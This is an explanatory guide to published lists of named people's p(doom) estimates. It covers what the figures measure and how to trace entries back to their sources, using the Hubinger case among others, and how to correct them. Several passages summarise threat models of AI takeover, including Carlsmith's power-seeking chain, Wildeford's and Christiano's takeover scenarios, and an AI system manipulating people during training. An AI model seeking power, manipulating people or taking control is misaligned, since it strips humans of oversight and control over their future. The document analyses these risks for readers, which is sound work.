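# Lists of named people's p(doom) estimates: how to read them, check them and compile them

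## What a p(doom) list is and where the lists came from

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Researchers, campaigners, journalists and the volunteers who edit Wikipedia have collected these estimates from interviews, essays and social media posts and published them as lists of named people. The table in Wikipedia's article on p(doom) had 39 names on 5 December 2026. It included estimates of less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta; 10–25% for Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; 50% for Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute; and above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

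Each entry in a published list like this one has a name, a figure, and sometimes a date, a note and a source. The 39 people were not all asked the same question. The compiler took their statements from podcast interviews, posts on X and long essays, and put them in a single column.

### What kind of number it is

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, meaning how strongly a person believes that something will happen, given what that person knows. Some other probabilities come from counting. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), opens with John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone who doubted his figure could recalculate it from the records. A p(doom) can't be checked this way, because doom from AI has never happened and there are no similar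 cases to count. A p(doom) of 20% doesn't mean that doom has struck in 20% of comparable cases, according to the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, or that doom is inevitable, despite the sound of the word.

Subjective probabilities have to obey some arithmetic. Someone who gives doom a 20% chance must give no doom 80%, and someone who puts extinction at 30% cannot put a wider category that includes extinction at 20%. The theory requires only this kind of consistency, and the Cosmos Institute argues that this makes the figure meaningless. If a forecaster gives a 17% chance to each of hundreds of different events, anyone can check the forecasts by counting how many of the events happened. P(doom) is about one event, so it can't be checked this way, and nothing short of doom would show that an estimate of 30% was too low.

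That is a good reason not to read 15% as if it came from a life insurance table, but I think it is a weaker reason to discard the figures, which still show roughly what people believe. LeCun and Yudkowsky evidently believe very different things.

Some people on these lists claim little accuracy for their own estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate often called a godfather of AI, gave 10–20% in August 2026 and told CNN that anyone who produces such estimates is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reported in the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

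### What the number can be about

"Doom" has no agreed meaning. *Disambiguating Doom* distinguishes between the death of billions, human extinction, and existential risk. The last term, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it, also covers anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth.

Extinction is the death of all humans, for example from an engineered virus. If ten thousand people survived the virus in bunkers, that would not be extinction, though many people would still call it doom. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, such as a world dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power forever. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. For example, people might live comfortably while AI systems run every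 government and company and humans cannot take back control.

The choice between these can matter more than any difference in outlook. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces a breakdown by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who split this century into thirteen scenarios and gave each a probability. Five of them count as existential catastrophes from AI:

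- a rogue AI takes control of the world (13%)
- humans keep control of AI but use it in ways that badly abuse animals or digital minds (7%)
- a small group seizes the world with AI's help (4%)
- a rogue AI kills everyone (1%)
- a small group seizes the world with AI's help and everyone dies in the process (0.2%)

They add up to 25.2%, but only the last two, which total 1.2%, are for extinction. Based on these numbers, which Wildeford has since revised, either "25%" or "1%" would have been an honest answer to a journalist who asked for a p(doom).

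A conditional probability assumes that something else happens first. The AI Impacts table gives two estimates from Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 10%, and the chance of a bad outcome if humans create something more intelligent than themselves this century at 20%. The two are consistent if the chance of creating such a thing is about one half, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A list that shows only the 20% could make Ord seem twice as worried as a list that shows only the 10% would.

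Conditional probabilities are also how some people build their figure in the first place. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, reached an estimate for 2070 in six steps, each assuming the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways turn out much harder to build than systems that do, yet look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
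4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more (65%).
5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity (40%).
6. That amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%. The sixth step separates disempowerment from existential catastrophe, because Carlsmith left a small chance that disempowerment would not amount to an existential catastrophe. Nate Soares of MIRI put different numbers into the same six steps and got 77%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%.

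People summarise a tally with its mean or its median. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, and the median is the middle answer when they are put in order. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the mean is 20% and the median is 5%.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), meaning the probability of the end of the world in general, and guessed that it was because "doom sells". Tyler's examples of overestimates were the Doomsday Clock, which had stood near midnight for half a century, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had drawn attention by giving a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*.

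In 2010 Tyler applied the term to AI in a criticism of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He argued that people who start an organisation to fight a risk have extreme views of it, attract others who share those views, and need donations, so they are a poor source for anyone who wants to know p(doom). Other readers reacted badly to this. Critics have since made much the same complaint about p(doom) lists.

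A LessWrong reader who searched for later uses found none for over a decade, until November 2021, when Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed in an online chat how an AI system might go wrong. In the log, which MIRI published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Yudkowsky describes a system that begins to manipulate people while still in training. Shah replies that he can see how this ends in catastrophe if the programmers ignore the warning sign, and adds in brackets that this is "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that their estimates might depend on it. He gives no number and does not explain the term, which suggests that it was already in private use, although he may have made it up on the spot.

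The term p(doom) became known to the wider public in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Fast Company and Australia's ABC News ran pieces on it in July, and on 6 December Kevin Roose wrote about it in the New York Times under the headline "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". According to Valuetainment's summary of his article, the term had gone from an inside joke among AI researchers to everyday talk among AI's critics and enthusiasts. Wikipedia's list now includes Roose's own estimate of 5–15%.

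### Four kinds of tally

Lists of such estimates existed before the term "p(doom)" became popular. In April 2020 Michael Aird, then working with the research organisation Convergence Analysis, announced a spreadsheet of every estimate he could find of the risk of extinction or similar disasters, from AI or any other cause. Aird (2020) explained in *Database of existential risk estimates* that one informal survey from 2008 had been turning up everywhere and had probably influenced people's careers, including his own. By one later account, the survey had only 13 participants. Aird expected Ord's newly published figures to take over the survey's role, and hoped that many estimates side by side would stop readers from anchoring on one. He opened the post with a blank copy of the spreadsheet so that people could write down their own numbers before they saw anyone else's.

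Aird's research table is for people who want to work with the estimates. It groups them by subject and keeps each estimator's original wording next to the percentage. When a reader sent in a prediction without a number from a book, Aird added the quotation and left the estimate blank. On the cover sheet, Aird cautions that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures, that it is often hard to tell exactly what someone was estimating, and that most entries come with little context. He last updated the table on 1 May 2023.

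AI Impacts drew heavily on Aird's database for its research table, which has 25 estimates from 15 people. The table has a column headed "What is Estimated?" and marks whether each figure is the person's latest, so one person can have several rows. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, has three for the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm: 60–70% with no safety work, 30–40% with a moderate amount and 10–20% in the best case. Anyone compiling a list with one row per person would have to choose among them. The table covers only people who work on AI safety, the wiki labels it an early draft, and nobody has changed it since December 2023. The source for one of Wildeford's figures is a Slack channel and a private conversation, which readers can't look up.

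The best-known campaign page is *List of p(doom) values* by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. It ranks 22 named people along with a few survey averages and, for scale, hazards such as Russian roulette. Each person has a short job description and a percentage that links to a source. Most have no date and no stated outcome. PauseAI defines p(doom) loosely, as the chance of "very bad outcomes", and warns that people use different definitions and often leave out the horizon, the date by which the outcome must occur. Below the ranking, PauseAI invites readers to join. Its aim gives it a motive to favour high figures, though the page also includes LeCun, near the bottom of the ranking.

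Wikipedia's list is a table that volunteers can edit at any time. It has columns for the name, photograph, figure, date, notes and reference. The notes identify the person, but there is no column for what the person was estimating. Footnotes explain this for some entries, but only 13 of the 39 entries have one, and nine entries have no date. This can make estimates hard to compare. AI Impacts lists the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2% in 2023, for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. Wikipedia lists him at 5–50% in October 2026, with a footnote that the figure depends on the definition of doom. He may have grown much more worried or answered a broader question, but we can't tell which from the figures alone.

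Most people will come across p(doom) lists as short lists inside news stories. Scribner's article appeared on 9 September 2026, the day after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. It lists five people: Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99%; Elon Musk at around 20%; Amodei at 10–25%; Hinton at 10–20%; and LeCun, who offers no number and calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner tells readers that some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, but he doesn't say which meaning each of the five has in mind.

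These lists were not researched independently. AI Impacts drew on Aird's work, and Scribner's sentence about how much the odds depend on whom one asks links to PauseAI's page. Wikipedia's entry for Yampolskiy cites, among other sources, a March 2024 post in which he gave his figure as 99.999999% and linked to the same PauseAI page. PauseAI's list thus seems to have prompted a statement that Wikipedia's list now records.

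### Why people make them

Campaigners use a tally to show that some people who build AI or study it for a living share their worry. "The head of Anthropic says up to 25%" is harder to dismiss than "a pressure group is afraid of AI". The exact definition matters less for this purpose than it would to a researcher, because even a vague 10% from the head of an AI company is surprising. It does matter if a reader takes the 10% for a forecast of extinction when the speaker meant something milder. That sort of confusion is one reason why *Stop talking about p(doom)* urges people to give up the term.

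Aird, by contrast, hoped a wide collection would show how much the estimates differ, and he told readers not to accept any of them without question. Journalists similarly use the spread as quick proof that experts have not settled the matter.

People also use p(doom) to gauge where someone stands on AI risk, whether they hear the number in conversation or read it in a list. In Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, someone who had spent almost a year at a Silicon Valley AI startup describes a house party in San Francisco where "So what's your p-doom?" came up as small talk soon after the introductions. The other guests can infer a good deal about the conversation they are going to have from an answer of 0.1% or 90%, even if nobody has defined doom.

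## Tracing an entry back to what the person said

To check an entry on a p(doom) list, a reader has to get back to the moment when the person spoke or wrote. The steps go in this order:

1. Find the exact words. For a post on X that means the post itself, and for a podcast the recording or transcript at the right minute. A news story or another list is only a lead.
2. Find the question. Someone who hears "Could AI wipe us out this century?" may give a different number from the one they would give to "What's your p(doom)?"
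3. Find the date on which the person said it. This can be years before the article that repeats it, or before the day when an editor looked up the page.
4. Look at the setting. People usually choose their words more carefully in a paper than in a live interview or a reply on social media.
5. Look for anything the person said afterwards that changes or explains the figure.

The first step is to find the person's exact words, because they often answer the other questions about an entry. Some references make this easy. For example, Wikipedia's link for Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, opens a video at 38 minutes 50 seconds, so readers don't have to watch the whole interview to find the passage.

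Sometimes a person gives a number in one place and explains what it measures in another. The developer known as 15, who founded the speech-synthesis site 15.ai, posted a figure of "<1%" on X on 9 September 2026 without defining doom. A day later, 15 explained that they meant the probability that humans are extinct by 2100 because of AI, and that they expected humanity to keep finding ways to intervene. Wikipedia's editors found both posts and put the definition in a footnote.

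People also change their estimates. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has an entry of more than 80% from December 2023, with a footnote that he had been at about 20% two years earlier. The streamer Destiny's entry of 5% comes from an interview entitled "Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End", so a checker who stopped listening at the first number would have recorded the wrong one.

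### What Evan Hubinger wrote

Hubinger's entry on Wikipedia is ">10%". It is a good entry to practise on because his statement was short and public, and many outlets repeated it within a day.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Five days later, his thread had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026).

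Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same evening. He began "Jacob is correct here" and said that people at Anthropic really do believe AI could kill all humans. He then wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), a story on the San Francisco news site SFist, embedded the full reply.

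Hubinger's statement is more precise than most statements behind p(doom) entries. The outcome is the death of all humans. The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, but he credits Hubinger with being clear about the outcome, when so many people use "existential risk" to mean different things. The horizon is ten years, ending in September 2036. The figure is a minimum, with no maximum given, so Hubinger might privately think 12% or 60%.

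Hubinger gave his number without being asked for his p(doom). He was backing up a claim by his colleague Coxon and wanted to show how seriously he meant it. The deadline in Coxon's claim was the end of the decade, but Hubinger's number had a different one, and the mismatch later caused a lot of confusion.

The reports give different dates for Coxon's announcement. Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, puts it on Monday, which was 7 September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), gives 9 September. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon posted on Tuesday and Hubinger replied the next day.

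Anyone can check the date from the posts themselves, because X builds the time of posting into the long ID number at the end of each post's web address. Coxon's first post went up at 5:04 pm on Tuesday 8 September in San Francisco, and Hubinger's reply at 6:27 pm. Monday is wrong in every time zone. Both posts went up on Tuesday in New York too, but in London it was already early Wednesday, so 9 September is a fair date for a reader there.

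A one-day error doesn't matter in this entry, but taking a date from whichever page is handy does more harm elsewhere on the list, as Shane Legg's entry shows below.

Hubinger was speaking for himself, and The Next Web's writer called the figure a personal estimate, not a company forecast. The post came weeks before Anthropic expected to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how people took the post either as a terrible communications mistake or as deliberate fear marketing. Neither reading changes what he wrote, but both are reasons to check what else he has said, and he soon said more.

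In a follow-up post, Hubinger wrote that "the risk from present models is low". The radio station Gaydio quoted this along with his explanation that he was worried about superintelligence, which he thought could arise when AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. The follow-up did not withdraw or lower the 10%, but it explained which systems he had in mind. Without that explanation, a reader might think he gave today's chatbots a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

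A news report can link a real quotation to the wrong post. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduces a BBC passage saying that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" in a post on X. The link in that sentence goes to his original reply, which does not contain the word. The quotation is real, but a reader who followed the link might well conclude that the BBC had made it up.

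### How the figure changed as people repeated it

CNN's Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman reversed what Hubinger said, writing in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that he believes the chance is "under 10%" over the next decade. The California broadcaster KEYT carried their story. Egypt Independent carried what looks like a later version, with added statements from Anthropic, including one from the Wednesday. Someone had evidently edited the text by then, but it still said "under 10%". If CNN later corrected its own page, the correction did not reach either copy.

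Because of one reversed symbol, a compiler who worked from the CNN story would have moved Hubinger from the people who are alarmed to the people who may not be. "Under 10%" fits Yann LeCun, whose entry is less than 0.01%, as well as it fits someone at 9%. Nolan avoided the problem by writing "greater than 10 percent" in words when she quoted Hubinger. That alters the quotation very slightly but makes it much harder to misread.

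The commonest mistake was about the deadline. It seems to have crept in by small changes of wording:

- Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which means by September 2036.
- The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in the body of the article and "within the decade" in the line under the headline.
- paddo summarised the figure as over 10% "this decade".
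- Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly in her newsletter Not-Ship. A few lines further on, she described his figure as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030".

The entry shortened Hubinger's ten years to about four at most. Giving the same probability for less than half the time attributes to him a much more frightening claim than the one he made.

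The 2030 date probably comes from Coxon's "by the end of the decade". Two other Anthropic researchers also posted that night and gave different periods. Hubinger gave the next decade, and Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes all three correctly, but its opening line combines their statements into a joint warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade".

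The mistake is understandable, because Hubinger began by saying that Coxon was correct, and Coxon's thread contained the earlier deadline. Readers could reasonably infer that Hubinger thinks extinction by 2030 is possible, but not that his 10% estimate applies to that deadline.

The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attaches Hubinger's number to Coxon's name and deadline, although the summary at the top of the article correctly attributes odds above 10% within the next decade to Hubinger. A careful compiler wouldn't rely on Auton AI News, which published the article, but someone searching for Coxon's p(doom) will find a headline like this and could easily copy it into a list.

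The 2030 version continued to circulate. Coxon told the television host Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years, and the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) wrote a rebuttal, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, with "by 2030" in its title. Marcus was answering Coxon, but a reader who had seen only Shendruk's paraphrase could easily think he was answering Hubinger too.

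Other changes were smaller. Maxwell's headline gives a "10% chance", which turns a minimum into an estimate. Her opening sentence adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's sentence and makes the figure describe the risk if nobody takes precautions. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* keeps "more than" in the headline but leaves out the ten years.

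*Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), a Fox Business article, has a headline that is accurate in every respect, including the time horizon. In the separate page title, which browsers show in a tab, a senior Anthropic official "admits" that the extinction risk is greater than 10 percent. The word "admits" presents the risk as a fact, but Hubinger was giving an opinion, and he had written "I personally think" to make that plain.

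Wikipedia's editors did better than most of the journalists. They list ">10%" in the table, dated 8 September, with a footnote defining this as the probability of human extinction "within the next decade" from 2026. But they cite a CNBC story instead of the post, so a reader has to trust CNBC or look for the post. The footnote also leaves out his remark about present models.

Even an accurate figure can mislead when it is set beside estimates for different outcomes or time periods. Axios restated Hubinger's estimate correctly in its piece on the extinction debate, but then grouped him with Hinton, Musk and Amodei to show that his view was not new. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Nolan called Hubinger's figure close to the result of a 2022 survey, in which the typical AI researcher gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose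 control of advanced AI, leading to extinction or something similarly severe. The percentages are close, but the survey result as she describes it covers a wider range of outcomes than Hubinger's estimate and has no ten-year limit.

### Whose date is it?

The dates in Wikipedia's table give a rough idea of how old the estimates are. Of the 39 entries, one is from 2022, six are from 2023, seven from 2024, eleven from 2025 and five from 2026. The other nine have no date. At least 14 people were therefore judging AI as it stood in 2024 or earlier, and Axios observed in September 2026 that the world behind these estimates had changed dramatically in just a year.

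A Wikipedia reference often has two dates, one for when the source was published and one for when an editor retrieved it. In at least three entries, the date in the table is the retrieval date instead of the publication date.

The worst case is the entry for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, which gives "c. 5–50%" and the date 23 May 2025. That is the day an editor retrieved the source, a question-and-answer post on LessWrong from 2011. The estimate is fourteen years older than the listed date and long predates ChatGPT, but a reader would naturally take it for the recent opinion of a man who runs AGI research at one of the largest AI companies.

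The entry for the investor Marc Andreessen is 0%, dated 19 June 2024. Its reference is a New Yorker article from March of that year, and June is when someone looked it up. The entry for Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has the same error, with a gap of only two days. That gap is too small to mislead anyone, but the repetition suggests that at least some editors think the date column is for when they looked up the source.

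Other entries have the date of a news report about an older estimate. Paul Christiano's 50% is dated 3 May 2023, when the Independent wrote about it, but he had published his own careful breakdown on 27 April. Toby Ord's 10% is dated October 2023, from an ABC News article, but he had published the number in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. The entry for Amodei's 10–25% cites and takes its date from a September 2025 Axios article, which has only the 25% in its headline. Amodei had given the full range on a podcast in 2023.

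With Legg's entry redated to 2011, 15 entries are from before 2025. Redating Ord's entry doesn't change that total, but it makes his the second oldest on the list.

Some of these people have commented on the subject since giving their estimates. Christiano joined OpenAI's board on 9 September 2026 and wrote that he expects humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if its builders don't get better at aligning it first. He gave no number, so this statement can't replace his 50% estimate from 2023, but a note could quote it as a more recent comment.

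A missing date also leaves readers no way to choose between two versions of an estimate. Wikipedia lists Elon Musk at "c. 10–20%" with no date. Shendruk's newsletter has a table of five people that puts Musk at 10–30%, while the other four figures match Wikipedia's exactly. He may have said both at different times, or one may be a copying error. If both were dated, a reader could at least tell which was newer.

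### Remarks that became figures

Some entries give a number that the person never offered as an estimate. Ranges need particular care, because people read "10–90%" like a range in a weather forecast, but it can mean quite different things.

The LessWrong interviewer asked Legg about the chance of human extinction as a result of badly done AI. Legg answered that it depended on the definition, and that extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year version he wrote "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. A list can fairly record this as 5–50% if it includes the "I don't know". The one-year limit matters too, and Wikipedia has no footnote for it.

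Holden Karnofsky, who formerly ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10–90%. The source is his essay about how people might align transformative AI if it arrived very soon, a kind of exercise he calls a nearcast. He wrote there that he did not have much sympathy for anyone who was highly confident that AI takeover would or would not happen, defining "highly confident" as odds under 10% or over 90%.

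So 10 and 90 are limits Karnofsky set for other people's estimates. Estimates of 15% and 85% would both fall within them, and he could hold either without contradicting himself. Wikipedia's footnote quotes the passage in full, which is more than most entries get. But the number in the table still looks like his p(doom), which the passage doesn't give.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who was previously at OpenAI, is also listed at 10–90%, with no footnote. The entry is dated 12 July 2023, the day Fast Company published its explainer on p(doom), which suggests that an editor took the figure from there and not from Leike directly. He might have been declining to answer, giving outer bounds as Karnofsky did, or sincerely saying that he couldn't narrow it down. A reader would need the original remark and the question before it to tell which.

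An editor made Roman Yampolskiy's entry, 99.9%–99.999999%, by combining two separate statements. Business Insider reported 99.9%, and Yampolskiy posted 99.999999% himself. Readers could mistake the range for his own careful statement of uncertainty.

The entries for Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and for Hassabis are both ">0%". The footnotes quote Altman calling the risk "big enough to take seriously" and Hassabis calling it "worth researching really carefully". Both describe how much attention the risk deserves, and neither quotation includes a number.

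As a translation, "more than 0%" is true but almost uninformative, since Yudkowsky's estimate and nearly every other one on the list are also more than 0%. It is also misleading, since anyone who sorts the column from low to high will probably put Altman and Hassabis at the bottom next to Andreessen, even though "big enough to take seriously" suggests a figure well above zero. Shendruk's table lists ">0%" for Altman without explanation, so her readers don't see the quotation that would have shown them what he meant.

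Two other entries are numbers based on comparisons. The software engineer Grady Booch compared the chance of doom to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would spontaneously move into a corner and suffocate him. Wikipedia lists this as "c. 0%", which seems fair because the event is so physically improbable that nobody needs to allow for it.

LeCun's "<0.01%" is harder to justify. According to the footnote, he called AI doom less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet over the next century at about one in a million, or 0.0001%. By that estimate, LeCun's comparison implies a figure at least a hundred times smaller than the limit in the table. More recently, he told Axios that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which many people would put far above 0.01%. Both comparisons show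 that LeCun thinks the risk is tiny, but they suggest different numbers, and there is no reason to think he had one in mind.

People also often quote LeCun's entry because it marks the low end of the range. A reader who sees him at less than 0.01% and Yudkowsky above 95% may assume that both men did the same calculation and got different answers.

### When to add a note and when to take the number out

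A footnote can repair an entry if the person gave the number as their own estimate but the list has the wrong date or omits the time horizon, a condition or a later clarification. In Hubinger's entry, a footnote of a dozen words kept the outcome and the ten-year horizon, which several newsrooms dropped or changed.

A footnote works much less well when the number was never the person's estimate, because readers copy the figure without the footnote, as Altman's row in the Not-Ship table shows. Karnofsky's footnote is accurate and complete, but someone can still take the midpoint of 10–90% and add 50% to an average. In such cases, it is better to remove the number and keep the words.

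On that basis, the entries discussed above need the following changes:

| Person | Figure on Wikipedia | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | >10% | Keep. Link to his post and add that he rates the risk from present models as low. |
| Legg | c. 5–50% | Keep. Change the date to 2011 and add the one-year limit and "I don't know". |
| Ord | 10% | Keep. Change the date to 2020 and add the horizon of 2120. |
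| Andreessen | 0% | Keep. Change the date to March 2024. |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Give the 2023 range and the 2025 figure separately, each with its own date. |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9%–99.999999% | Give the two statements separately. |
| Leike | 10–90% | Mark as unchecked until someone finds the original remark. |
| LeCun | <0.01% | Replace with his comparison, unless he has given the number himself. |
| Altman, Hassabis | >0% | Remove the number and keep the quotation. |
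| Karnofsky | 10–90% | Remove the number and keep the quotation. |

The table can keep people who have no proper number and list them without a percentage, just as Aird's database includes a prediction without a number. Removing them would leave out Altman and Hassabis, who run two of the most important AI companies in the world and whose views readers want to know. It would also tilt the table further towards people who enjoy giving numbers.

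An entry should be removed entirely only when nothing in it is the person's own. If somebody added Coxon to the list at 10% by 2030 because of Chen's headline, a footnote wouldn't fix the entry, because the number is Hubinger's, who is already on the list.

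## Finding out which outcome, deadline and conditions a number covers

A compiler can get an entry's speaker, wording and date right and still be unable to compare it with the next entry. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, illustrates the general problem with an invented expert who says that the economy of Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis. Nobody can show that the expert was wrong, because the expert hasn't defined a currency crisis or set a deadline. Harford describes the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wants forecasters to give both a definition and a deadline.

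P(doom) figures often lack both a stated outcome and a deadline. Many also depend on a condition, such as humans building superintelligence or nobody working on safety. People compiling lists usually drop the condition first, because it takes the most words to state.

Some writers make these details easy to find. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, defines "x-risk" in his opening paragraph as extinction caused by AI, though the term is usually short for existential risk, which is wider. He later mentions the belief that there is a 30% chance of AI killing us all within five years, which he says is not extreme in some circles. He doesn't hold this belief himself, but a compiler could list it as worded because it has a number, an outcome, a cause and a deadline.

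### What happens to people

Paul Christiano's entry on Wikipedia is 50%. In April 2023, after he had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen some people misinterpret them, he published a breakdown that answers several versions of the question at once:

| Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| – systems that humans built | 15% |
| – smarter systems that AI built later | 7% |
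| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because AI took over | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as more destructive wars | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and humans have failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping people. People might survive a takeover, and he thinks the future that follows might not even be objectively terrible.

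The 46% is the sum of 22% for a takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as people driving themselves crazy or creating a permanent dystopia. Adding the 22% and the 20% would count the 11% twice.

So Christiano's p(doom) could be 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what the questioner means by doom. The 50% on Wikipedia refers to the widest outcome. He asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

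Wikipedia's editors added a footnote with the narrower figures, but it gives about 20% for "human extinction", while Christiano's 20% was for most humans dying. When a reader asked, he explained that "most" meant more than half, so about four billion people could survive that outcome. The editors' mistake is partly understandable, because Christiano had called the 9% an "extinction probability" in one line of his own post. He later admitted that this was imprecise.

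Other lists give different numbers for Christiano. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a blog post from the month before the breakdown, gives 10–20%. The table by AI Impacts gives 10%, from a 2019 interview, but that figure is how much worse the future is, on average, because of our failure to align AI, rather than the probability of an event. It would be 10% if there were a 10% chance of losing all of the future's value, or if we were certain to lose a tenth of it. The table marks it as his most recent estimate, although its editors were still making changes in December 2023, months after he published the breakdown.

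A reader might find 10%, 10–20% and 50% given for Christiano on three lists. These figures are answers to different questions, so they don't show that he grew steadily more alarmed.

### Amodei's 25%

In its September 2026 article on the extinction debate, Axios gave Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction and, two sentences later, Dario Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's estimate covers a wider range of outcomes, so readers can't conclude from his higher number that he is more worried than Hinton.

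Amodei's 25% is for things going "really badly", which includes extinction, so his figure for extinction alone could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. Other people's breakdowns show how much the share can vary. In Peter Wildeford's scenarios, extinction made up 1.2 points of a 25.2% chance of existential catastrophe. The same share of Amodei's 25% would be about 1%. In Christiano's breakdown, most people die in 20 points out of 46, and that share would give Amodei about 11% for mass death. Neither figure is Amodei's view, and the calculation only shows that there is no standard rate for converting "really badly" into "everyone dies".

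The outcome became vaguer still as people repeated the number. Wikipedia lists Amodei at 10–25% without a footnote on what he meant. The software developer Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, looked at that entry during the panic of September 2026 and took it as the probability of "something bad happening". Shendruk told her readers that p(doom) is the probability of human extinction, so one who then looked up Amodei on Wikipedia would have read the same figure as a 10–25% chance that everyone dies.

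One way to avoid this is to sort the estimates before comparing them. The website behind Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots named people's figures and gives them different markers for four questions:

- Will AI kill everyone?
- Will AI end humanity or permanently subjugate it?
- Will humans lose control of AI?
- Will things go very badly?

These questions make a decent checklist for identifying the outcome, though many statements are too vague to sort confidently. Amodei's statement belongs under the last question and Hinton's, as Axios reports it, under the first.

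### Alice and Bob

A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* made up a short conversation to show how two people can seem to disagree about the future when they don't.

Alice says her p(doom) is 90%. She means that humans will very probably lose control of their future, and she isn't especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob takes doom to mean death and asks why AI would kill everyone. Alice asks for his number. He replies that it's about 5%, and that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob sees only a 5% chance of humans losing control of their future.

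In fact Bob thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, so he is even more confident of it than Alice is. Yet a list would put them 85 points apart, with Alice among the pessimists and Bob among the optimists. Their real disagreement is over whether disempowerment is acceptable, and Bob would accept it in exchange for having AI. A list of numbers doesn't show this disagreement, and Alice and Bob might never discover it themselves if they spent the evening arguing over 90% and 5%.

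The same confusion can hide a disagreement. Suppose two people both say 20%, but one thinks that AI might take humans apart for their atoms, while the other thinks that people might slowly lose control while living long and pleasant lives. They would look identical on a list, although they would probably want quite different government policies.

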